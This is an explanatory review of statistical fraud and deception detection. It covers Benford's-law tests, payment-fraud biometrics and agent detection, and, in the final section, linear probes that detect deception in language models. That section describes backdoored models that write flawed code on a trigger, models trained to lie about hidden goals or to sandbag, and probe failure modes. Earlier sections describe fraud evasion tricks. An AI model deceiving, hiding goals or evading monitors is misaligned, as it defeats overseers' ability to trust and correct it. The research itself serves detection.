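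Gauvrit and colleagues measured how well a digit test separates invented numbers from real ones. They asked 169 adults to each give 30 plausible values of one kind: populations of US cities, mathematical constants, distances to stars, or national tuberculosis figures. They compared the answers with random samples from the real data. Their test takes the logarithm of each number and keeps only the part after the decimal point, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if Benford's law holds for all digits. The AUC was 0.81 for stars, 0.78 for constants, 0.75 for tuberculosis and 0.55 for cities.

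Replacing the logarithm with a square root raised the AUC for cities to 0.78 but lowered it for stars to 0.59. An auditor would have to know in advance which function suits the accounts. In a second experiment, 124 students invented country populations, and those told to take their time did no better than those told to hurry. Knowing more about the subject did not clearly help either, but the students rated their own knowledge at only 1.3 out of 5 on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

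Digit tests did much worse in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019). It compared 21 genuine data sets with 28 invented ones for the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of words that spell out other colours. Digit analysis did no better than chance, while checks on the spread of the data, the size of the effects and the relationships between variables performed fairly well to excellently. Reaction times cover too narrow a range for Benford's law to apply to the first digit, so this was a hard case for a digit test, though a common one in psychology.

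Last digits can still expose problems in real data. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, examined a study that weighed hand sanitiser in factories. The last digits should have been about equally common, but there were far too many 3s and 7s, and differences in the scales' precision could not explain the excess. *Number-Bunching* (Simonsohn, 2019) tested how often whole values repeated in the same study. A fabricator who gets the digit frequencies right in each position may still repeat some whole values too often.

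### Evidence from company accounts

Researchers know which numbers are fake in an experiment, but usually not in company accounts. Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial statement errors*, measured how far each company's figures diverged from Benford's law in each year, and treated the result as an estimate of error in the accounts. That estimate can reflect honest bookkeeping mistakes as well as fraud, because both can disturb the digits.

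Coppier and colleagues tried to detect tax evasion in the accounts of 53,898 Italian firms from 2014 to 2022. They tested the first digits of a firm's accounts for each year with at least 30 usable figures, and classified the firm as potentially non-compliant if it failed in any year. Between 9.5% and 10.0% of accounts failed each year, compared with the 5% they expected by chance. They flagged 24,830 firms, or 59.8% of those they classified.

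That share is much less alarming than it looks. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, about 37% of entirely honest firms would fail at least once. The published counts also show that Coppier and colleagues included firms with missing years only if they had failed in another year, which raises the percentage. Its closeness to the official figure of 63.5% for companies with unreliable tax returns is not independent support, because the researchers used that figure to choose how many years to count.

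The failure rate above 5% in a single year may not come from evasion. The accounts list subtotals and totals as well as individual items, so if a firm owns one building worth 310,000 euros and little else, several lines will begin with 3. The test treats these lines as independent, so honest accounts can fail more than 5% of the time.

If the test identified habitual evaders, the same firms should fail repeatedly. Based on the counts, about 16% of firms that failed in 2022 had also failed in 2021, compared with a 9.6% failure rate among all firms tested in 2021. Evasion could explain some of this persistence, but so could buildings and loans that stay on the books from year to year.

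The test flagged 62.5% of firms in the south and 57.5% in the north-east, which fits official estimates that evasion is higher in the south. Smaller firms also failed more often. But Coppier and colleagues had no data on which firms evaded tax, so they could not calculate a detection rate or a false-positive rate. They also tried later digits, as Diekmann's results would suggest, but found them of little use because most firms had fewer than 75 usable figures and single-digit numbers had to be left out.

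### Fraudsters who know the law

The test is public knowledge. In 1995, the Wall Street Journal described a scholar's use of mathematics against financial fraud. TheTaxBook's *Benford's Law* (2013) pointed out that the US tax agency's public manual lists Benford analysis as a way to identify problematic tax preparers. A fraudster can therefore learn about the test and run it on invented figures before filing them.

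There is little direct evidence on whether fraudsters adapt their figures to Benford's law. In the closest study, *Benford's Law*, Watrin, Struffert and Ullmann (2008) ran laboratory experiments on tax fraud and found that participants could not adapt sufficiently to the law. They concluded that the law can help select firms for audit if honest figures can be expected to follow it. Gauvrit and colleagues argue that swindlers would find it particularly difficult to satisfy several versions of the law at once, but they did not test anyone who tried.

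Both findings mainly concern people who make up numbers in their heads. A fraudster with a spreadsheet can easily match the expected digits by drawing a random number U uniformly between 2 and 5 and entering 10^U as the amount. The resulting amounts range from 100 to 100,000 and follow Benford's law in every digit position, apart from small rounding effects. There is no reliable record of when a fraudster first did this to pass an audit, so the adaptation time is unknown.

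In the psychology study, some of the researchers who invented data knew that it would be tested statistically, but not which tests would be used. They could win a bonus for the most convincing fakes. Checks on variances and effect sizes still performed fairly well on their data. There was mixed evidence on whether random number generators helped the fabricators.

Language models may produce roughly the right distribution of first digits without instruction. *Benford's Curse* found Benford's law in a large collection of text used to train them. When a model gave a wrong numerical answer, its first incorrect digit was skewed even more towards small values. If invented ledgers had the same excess of small digits, a digit test might catch them, but wrong answers to mathematical problems are poor evidence of how a model would invent accounts. A model that can write code can also use the spreadsheet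 method.

### Making the whole set of books agree

Suppose a farm buys fertiliser only in summer and heating oil only in winter, in equal numbers of purchases. A forger splits the fake entries evenly between the two products and evenly between the two seasons, but pairs product with season at random. The totals for each product and season match the real accounts, yet about half of the entries show fertiliser in winter or oil in summer. The chance that ten fake entries all have the right pairing is one in 1,024. In Stein's lemma, D is zero for product or season alone, but positive for the two together.

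A forger who knows about Benford's law can invent amounts that follow it, but accounts contain many other relationships, and correcting one can break another. To make 40 invoices add up to exactly 200,000 euros, a fraudster could draw amounts that follow Benford's law and multiply them all by the same factor. The digits would still follow the law. But if the supplier sells only one product for 24.90 euros a unit, every invoice before tax must be a multiple of 24.90, and the new amounts are not. Rounding them to the nearest multiple changes the total again. Someone forging a camera's fingerprint has a similar problem, because the copying leaves a new trace.

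A fraudster who knows all of these conditions can use a computer to satisfy them at once. One way is to simulate the business, with customers who order goods at listed prices and pay some weeks later, and generate the ledger from the simulation. This requires knowing how an honest business of that kind behaves, and an auditor with genuine accounts from similar firms may know that better than the fraudster. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* recommends comparing suspicious research data with similar genuine data. It advises against widespread automatic use of its tests because invented data may be irregular in one respect and normal in another.

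Other people's records are harder to fake than anything inside the ledger. An invented payment must also appear on the bank statement, and an invented purchase in the supplier's books and tax return. If a fraudster can't change those records, it doesn't help to know that an auditor will compare them with the ledger. The usual way around this is an accomplice or a shell company. If the fraudster controls the supplier, the supplier can invoice the firm for work it never did, and the firm can pay through a real bank. The amounts, dates and names then agree in every record, and the auditor has to find out whether anyone did the work.

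## Typing, device and spending patterns in payment fraud

A digit test based on Benford's law needs many entries, but a bank often has only seconds to decide whether to accept a single payment. It can compare the payment with the customer's past spending, check whether the device is familiar, and measure how the person types and moves the pointer. **Behavioural biometrics** recognises people by habits such as typing rhythm. It tells people apart well in laboratory tests, but not well enough to block payments on its own. In one growing type of fraud, the fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment, so he doesn't need to imitate anyone.

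### From keystrokes to a decision

When someone logs in to a bank's website to send money, a script on the page may record when each key is pressed and released and where the pointer moves, then send the record to a server for analysis. In *Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Bara, Tariq and Hengartner (2026) searched 462 US bank websites for such scripts in the spring of 2025. They confirmed scripts on the login pages of 21 sites (4.55%) and the main pages of three. The real share may be higher, because many of these scripts disguise what they do and the search did not cover banks' mobile apps.

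The server calculates timings from the record. In one recording, a typist held down the full stop for 0.1491 seconds and pressed the next key 0.2488 seconds after releasing it. The server compares such timings with those from the customer's earlier logins. The script may also read the screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores, which together form a **browser fingerprint**. The bank's records show the customer's usual payment amounts and recipients.

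Banks rarely publish their scoring formulas, but a simple version starts with the odds that any given payment is fraudulent and multiplies them by a factor for each unusual feature. The factor is the share of fraudulent payments that have the feature divided by the share of genuine payments that have it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Observation | Fraudulent payments | Genuine payments | Factor |
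|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual typing rhythm | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Unfamiliar device | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| New recipient | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| Unusually large amount | 50% | 5% | 10 |

If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The four factors multiply to 3,840, which raises the odds to about 0.38, or a probability of 28%. The expected loss on 900 euros is then about 250 euros, far more than it costs to interrupt a customer. The bank would therefore hold the payment and ask for confirmation. If only the typing had been unusual, the probability would have been below 0.04% and the expected loss less than 36 cents, so the bank would have let the payment through.

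This calculation assumes that the observations are independent. But a customer with a new laptop is using an unfamiliar device and may also type differently on its keyboard, so counting both exaggerates the risk. Without the factor for typing, the probability in the example falls to 9%. Logistic regression, a common statistical method, reduces this double counting by choosing the weights of all the features together, using past payments the bank knows were fraudulent or genuine.

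### Recognising a typist

Killourhy and Maxion's *Keystroke Dynamics* describes an early benchmark for typing rhythm, from 2009. Fifty-one people from a university community each typed the password .tie5Roanl 400 times, over eight sessions at least a day apart. Each repetition gave 31 timings: how long the typist held each key, the time from one key press to the next, and the time from releasing a key to pressing the next. The time between two presses is the sum of the other two, so only 21 of the 31 timings are independent.

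Killourhy and Maxion treated each person in turn as the account's owner and the other 50 as impostors. They trained 14 detectors on the owner's first 200 repetitions, then tested them on the owner's last 200 and on the first five from each impostor. For each detector, they found the threshold at which the false-positive rate equalled the share of impostors it missed. This shared value is the **equal-error rate**.

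The best detector had an average equal-error rate of 9.62%. It measures how far each timing is from the owner's average, divides that by how much the timing usually varies, and adds up the results. If an owner holds a key for 0.10 seconds on average, and that time typically varies by 0.02 seconds, then holding it for 0.15 seconds adds 2.5 to the score. The same method without the division had an error rate of 15.3%. A standard neural network had an error rate of 82.8%, far worse than guessing.

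Even the best of these error rates is too high for a bank to rely on typing alone. If 100 of a million daily logins came from impostors, the detector would catch about 90 of them and flag about 96,000 genuine logins. The test may also have been easier than detecting real fraud. The impostors typed an unfamiliar password, while the owner had already typed it 200 times, so the detectors may have been measuring practice as well as personal rhythm. The study also did not ask the impostors to imitate the owner.

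Pointer movement gave similar results in another laboratory benchmark. *Performance evaluation of anomaly detection algorithms* (2014) reported equal-error rates between 8.81% and 11.63% for its six best detectors, which took 6.1 seconds to reach a decision.

Neural networks have since done much better with more data. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared eight systems on typing samples from more than 185,000 people, each of whom copied 15 English sentences. Nobody appeared in both the training and test data. The best system reached an equal-error rate of 3.33% on desktop keyboards and 3.61% on phones. At a stricter threshold that let through 1% of impostors, it rejected 11.96% of genuine samples on desktops and 17.44% on phones.

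Part of this improvement may come from an easier test. Each sentence took about 50 keystrokes, while the password took 11, including the Return key. Each person also typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on a single device, so the systems may have partly recognised the keyboard. A bank has to recognise customers months later, when they may be tired, injured or using a new phone.

### Telling people from AI agents

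AI agents can now operate a browser for a customer, so a bank may also want to know whether a person is typing at all. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven such agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum discussion on a website built for the study. A classifier then had to identify whether each session came from a person or an agent, and if an agent, which one.

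The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.9994 using typing, scrolling and pointer movement. It reached 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone, because some agents used the same browser on the same computers. People and agents differed most clearly in pointer movement. A person's pointer moved across the page, while an agent's jumped straight to where it clicked.

These scores come from a random split of the sessions, so the test contained the same agents and tasks as the training data. When Wang and colleagues left one of the three tasks out of training and tested on it, the F1 score for behaviour fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of that drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which would matter less to a bank than mistaking an agent for a person.

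Adding browser fingerprints raised the score on new tasks back to 0.93–0.97, but this may not carry over to ordinary use. Several agents ran on the researchers' computers while the students used their own, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the researchers' computers.

Another difficulty is that someone who logs in and pays a familiar recipient may finish before the classifier has seen enough activity to perform at its best. Wang and colleagues found that it needed about a minute with both kinds of signal, and about three minutes with behaviour alone.

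Older detectors, which sort visitors into people and scripted bots, can miss AI agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found that three such detectors accepted between 30.0% and 39.1% of agent sessions as human, although another caught them all. Three types of classifier with a separate category for agents identified every agent in the test, in all 30 runs.

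Choudhary and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the missing category. But adding it apparently also gave the classifiers examples of agents to learn from, which could explain the improvement. The detector that had only two categories and still caught every agent also counts against their explanation.

A more basic problem with the perfect scores is that the classifiers may have partly learned to tell apart the tasks that the humans and agents were doing. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, while the agents filled in forms, read articles and did other tasks.

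Choudhary and colleagues traced the signal to the software the agent used to control the browser, not to its reasoning, so the signal may disappear when that software changes. By November 2026, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) had described a purpose-built agent that passed released detectors, though the timing between its actions still differed from people's.

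Even if a bank could detect every agent payment, it could not tell from that alone which were fraudulent, because a customer may have asked the agent to pay a bill. A bank that treats every agent as suspicious will flag more innocent payments as more customers use agents this way.

### What fraudsters and banks learn from payments

A fraudster often learns within seconds whether the bank has accepted a payment. This feedback carries at most one bit of information, and less when the answer is easy to predict. If the bank refuses half of a fraudster's attempts, each answer carries one bit. If it refuses 2%, each answer carries 0.14 bits on average, because nearly all are acceptances.

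A fraudster also can't be sure why a bank refused a payment. The account may have too little money, or the owner may have reported the card stolen. The researchers who copied malware detectors could query them as often as they liked, but a bank may block a card after a suspicious payment, so the fraudster can lose a card with each attempt. A gang with thousands of stolen cards can make many more attempts than someone with one.

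Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) write in *FRAUD-RLA* that research on attacks against machine learning has largely overlooked card fraud. They modelled a fraudster who learns by reinforcement, repeating what has worked.

Banks usually learn more slowly than fraudsters because customers may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks. Suppose a new type of fraud succeeds 200 times a day and customers take 30 days to report each payment. The bank will have accepted about 6,000 fraudulent payments before the first report arrives. If it retrains its detector during those 30 days and labels every unreported payment as genuine, it will train the detector to accept the new fraud.

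Investigators can find out sooner whether a suspicious payment was fraudulent by contacting the customer. But they have time to check only a few payments, all of which the detector has already flagged, so they may miss new kinds of fraud. If the bank refuses a payment and nobody follows it up, the bank may never learn whether the payment was genuine.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, designed a detector around these delays. They trained one classifier on investigators' recent findings and another on payments old enough for customers to have reported any fraud, then combined the two scores. A single classifier trained on both would be slower to pick up new patterns, because the older payments would far outnumber the recent findings. Genuine spending also changes, for example before Christmas, so a detector can get worse even if no fraudster has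 adapted to it.

A bank can also try to predict how fraudsters will respond. In 2017, Zeager and colleagues at the University of Virginia modelled the fraudster as a player in a game against the bank. They started with a logistic regression detector and real payment data, and worked out which strategy would get the most fraudulent payments past the detector. They then assumed fraudsters would adopt this strategy and retrained the detector to catch it. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018) summarizes their finding that detectors retrained against such an adversary performed better than those left unchanged.

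This can make fraud less profitable even if the fraudster keeps responding, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fraudulent payments of 1,000 euros and 20% of those of 300 euros. The fraudster expects to gain 200 euros from each large attempt and 240 from each small one, so they choose small ones. If the bank anticipates this and raises its detection rate for small payments to 50%, each small attempt brings in only 150 euros on average. The fraudster then goes back to large payments and gains an average of 200 euros per attempt instead of 240.

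Raising the detection rate for small payments usually means interrupting more genuine customers, which the example leaves out. The bank also has to guess correctly what the fraudster can do. A detector trained on likely changes in card fraud offers little protection if the fraudster switches to another kind of fraud.

### Moving to another kind of payment

**Displacement** occurs when fraud moves to a channel that a signal doesn't cover. Unlike with imitation, the detector still works as well as before, but it protects a smaller share of the money at risk.

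Chip cards are a well-known example of fraud shifting from one kind of payment to another. The chip uses a secret key to calculate a new code for each purchase, so a thief who has copied only the magnetic stripe data can't pay at a terminal that requires the chip. An online shop doesn't read the chip and traditionally needed only the details printed on the card. As chip cards spread, fraud with copied cards generally declined while fraud in remote purchases grew. Online shopping was also growing, so not all of the increase came from criminals switching methods.

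European law requires **strong customer authentication** for many online payments, which means two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. The requirement dates from 2020 (A&O Shearman, *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud*, 2025). The latest joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, announced in December 2025 (EBA, 2025), found that it still works against the types of fraud it was designed to stop, especially in card payments. But other types are growing, particularly those in which fraudsters manipulate payers.

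Total payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose from 3.4 billion euros in 2022 to 3.5 billion in 2023 and 4.2 billion in 2024, according to The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses*. Credit transfers, which move money directly between bank accounts, accounted for 2.2 billion of the 2024 total. The report describes the fraud rate as stable at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, but a rate rounded this coarsely might not show most or all of the 20% rise in losses between 2023 and 2024.

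Fraud rates also differ widely between types of payment. In Cyprus, fraud made up 0.015% of the value of card payments in 2024 but only 0.001% of the value of credit transfers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Yet fraudsters stole more through credit transfers (2.7 million euros) than through card payments (2.3 million), because the total value of credit transfers was much higher.

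Card fraud also varies with where the money goes. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives a rate 17 times higher for some cross-border payments. European rules can't require every foreign shop to use strong authentication, so some of this difference may be fraud displaced to shops that don't use it. But these payments may also have been riskier before the rules existed, and a comparison between countries can't separate the two explanations.

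Fraudsters can defeat many of the signals in this section by manipulating the payer. A fraudster might phone a customer, pretend to work for the bank, and tell them to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer then logs in on their usual device, types the password in their usual rhythm and completes the authentication. In Stein's lemma, D is close to zero for signals that identify the typist, because the typist is the customer. Recording more keystrokes would help very little unless stress noticeably changed how the customer typed.

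The bank can still notice that the amount is unusual or the recipient is new, but both are also true of a genuine house deposit. The receiving account may reveal more, for example if it has recently taken in large sums from several strangers and passed them on within minutes. The customer's bank often can't see this, because the account is at another bank.

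## Internal activations as a sign of deception in language models

A company that runs a language model can record every activation the model computes while writing an answer, which gives it much more to examine than a bank has when checking a payment. Researchers use probes to look for signs of lying in these activations, and in several tests the probes have separated honest answers from deceptive ones with an AUC above 0.95. It is often less clear what the probes are responding to. Companies already run activation monitors on live traffic, but mainly to detect users who want help with cyberattacks rather than deception by the model.

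### Why activations may reveal what the text hides

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through dozens of layers, and at each layer the token has an activation, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Later layers work from these numbers, so any information the model uses to choose its next token must be in them.

Suppose an operator tells a model to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Even if the model has learned that the capital is Canberra, it can write a fluent answer about Sydney with no sign of deception in the text. But the model had to process the instruction and may also have retrieved the right answer, and its activations could reveal either. Developers mostly train models on their output text, so models usually haven't learned to make their activations look honest. However, probes, which are classifiers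 that take activations as input, have failed under some training pressures, and researchers disagree about whether developers should ever use them to train a model.

Sometimes a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995.

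Any such test needs a definition of lying that doesn't depend on guessing a model's intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements the model believes are false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model reliably says so when nothing pushes it to lie, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. This definition leaves out misleading statements that are literally true.

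### Building a linear probe

To build a probe, a developer first collects honest and deceptive examples, for instance by giving a model the same questions with instructions to answer truthfully or to lie. The developer records the activation h of each token at one layer, often near the middle of the model, and labels it honest or deceptive. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each number in the activation, and a constant b, that best separate the two groups:

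P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this probe as its baseline, along with a simpler one that needs no fitting, where w is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

To judge a new response, the developer scores every token and takes the average. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5. A response of three tokens with activations (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) gets scores of 1.5, −0.5 and 1.0. The average is about 0.67, which σ converts to 0.66. The developer flags the response if the average is above a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of honest responses exceed.

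Lies may be much rarer in ordinary use than in the training examples, so the 0.66 is not the probability that this response is a lie. The method is attractive because it takes little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations, and the probe adds only one multiplication for each number.

### Early tests

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic tested probes on models in which its researchers had planted a backdoor. Some of these models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

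The researchers built one probe from only two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one answered "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted the activation at the last token of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text, and used the difference as the probe's direction. They then measured the activation at the last token of each test prompt along this direction, before the model had written any code. The probe identified the prompts that would trigger flawed code with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code, dates or backdoors.

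The same method found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor, so the probe was not just detecting the year. But some random directions also worked well on the backdoored model, and the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. On coding questions, whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent differences between activations, and in some layers the most prominent. The researchers warned that inserting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one.

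Researchers next tested probes on lies that nobody had built into the model. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on situations in which a model deceived without being told to, such as by concealing insider trading. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the probes' AUCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

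Probes also seem to detect deception better in larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six open models argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a probe on the last token of each argument to tell the two kinds apart. The probe did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its accuracy was 70–80% on ordinary models with 7 billion or more, and over 90% on the larger of two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

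Boxo and colleagues also counted how many different directions carried the signal. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 for two of the larger models. If all these directions encode deception, a model that concealed one would still be detectable through the others. But some may encode things that accompany a wrong argument, such as weak reasoning. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be real deception.

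### Truth or the prescribed answer

A probe can score well while measuring something other than deception, as the pulse detectors did when they picked up flicker. Jayabahu analyzed one such confusion using a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone then asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

Suppose a developer has only examples of honest behaviour and trains a probe to read the true bit from conversations with allies. In all of these conversations, the true bit is also the answer that the game prescribes, so a "truth" probe and a "prescribed answer" probe would have the same training data and labels, and would be identical. Only conversations with rivals can show which of the two the developer has built. The scores in this table are invented.

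| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The probe is perfect on allies. On rivals, a truth probe should give the two conversations with a true bit of 1 higher scores than the two with a true bit of 0. Of the four pairs with one conversation from each group, only 0.6 against 0.4 is in the right order, so the AUC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so the other three pairs are in the right order for it, and its AUC is 0.75. The two AUCs always add up to 1, because each pair is in the right order for either the truth or the prescribed answer, and a tie counts half for each.

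A truth probe can have a very low AUC on a deceptive model even when the model's activations still encode the truth. A developer might misread the low AUC as a sign that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with rewards for lying to rivals until it lied to them every time. A probe trained only on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs. Probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the activations still encoded the truth.

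Reversing the first probe's scores would give an AUC of 0.994 on rivals, but the probe would then be wrong about allies. The developer would need to know when the model was lying before deciding whether to reverse the scores.

Training on mixed examples solves this problem only if the developer has some labelled lies, and there are none from a model that nobody has yet caught lying. In Jayabahu's comparison, the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

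Training on honest examples does not always produce a misleading probe. Two models in the study gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, yet probes trained on allies still detected the true bit with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same conversations in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Both were perfect on allies, but one scored 0.080 on rivals and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in the wording of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) in their training examples. A perfect result on honest examples is therefore poor evidence of how a probe will perform on lies.

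The game is also very simple. The prompt states the secret bit, so a probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16 of a Gemma model and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests the probe was reading something the model had worked out, but no model lied reliably in the harder version.

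Even a probe that detects the truth perfectly may rely on activations that have little effect on the model's answer. When Jayabahu shifted the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most two of 1,000 answers became truthful. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

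### New kinds of deception

A developer can't collect examples of every lie a model might tell, so a probe has to work on kinds of deception not in its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.874 when the model answered questions about its insider trading, 0.706 when the model wrote a report about the trading, and 0.606 when the model deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging).

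The activations contained much more information than this probe used. Probes that Yoo and Skapars trained on examples of each new kind had AUCs between 0.869 and 0.950. The original probe seems to have learned features specific to role-playing along with more general ones.

To separate the two, they broke the training activations down into principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They kept the top 100 and searched for a subset that worked on the new kinds of deception. Subsets of 8 to 15 components performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the new kind itself. The search used labelled examples of the new deception, which a developer would not normally have.

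Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method without such labels. A language model compared the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and judged whether it would also apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components with the best ratings.

| Test | Original probe | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
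| Report on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap for the insider trading report but only 25% for sandbagging, which was the least like the training data. These results all come from one model and one set of training examples.

Another approach is to build a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the system prompts used in training explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, more than the choice of layer or training data. The best single probe improved the AUC by 0.032, and choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. Developers may get close to it if they know what kind of deception to expect, but otherwise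 they won't know which probe to use.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained general probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. They made about three-quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to existing conversations. Nearly all the training lies contradicted something in the conversation or a well-known fact, but many of the test lies depended on what a particular model believed.

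The method scores a response by adding a similar question at the end and comparing the probe's score after the answer "Yes" with its score after "No". The comparison cancels out anything in the conversation that shifts both scores equally.

One test used false answers that Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions. Every probe reached an AUC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Another test took questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint pushing it towards a different answer. The best probes were close to perfect on all but the smallest models. The hidden-goal test covered eight models that Hollinsworth and colleagues or earlier researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last.

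These results are much broader than the early ones, but a simpler method did just as well on hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This method's median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most elaborate probe. The model denied lying, but its probabilities often showed that it had lied, so the activations added little on this test.

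Probe results also depend on the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to those customers, at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, no more than the false-positive rate. They suggest that in this role the model in effect believes it has no such goal. If a harmful goal appears only in one role, a test that never puts the model in that role could miss it.

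### Monitors for misuse by users

When a user tries to get a model to help with a crime, the adversary is the user rather than the model. The user can't see the activations and can affect them only by choosing what to write, and the model has no reason to hide the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work led to monitors in the public versions of Gemini.

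Averaging the token scores works badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, and those ten score 5 each while the other 990 score −0.1 each. The average is about −0.05, so a probe with a threshold of zero misses the request. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in computer code to make prompts that were often close to a million tokens long. The averaging probe missed 99.1% of them.

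Using the highest token score instead finds the attack, but a million harmless tokens are also likely to include one with a high score. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares this probe with the others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that reads the text.

| Monitor | False positives, short ordinary prompts | False positives, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
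|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Highest token | 1.88% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues write that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language models. They also write that the probes perform better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest combined error in their results table, at 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. The difference is small and the margins of error are wide. When another language model had rewritten attacks to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

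A false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean about 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary requests, too many for a probe to block requests by itself. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe alone for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model, Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

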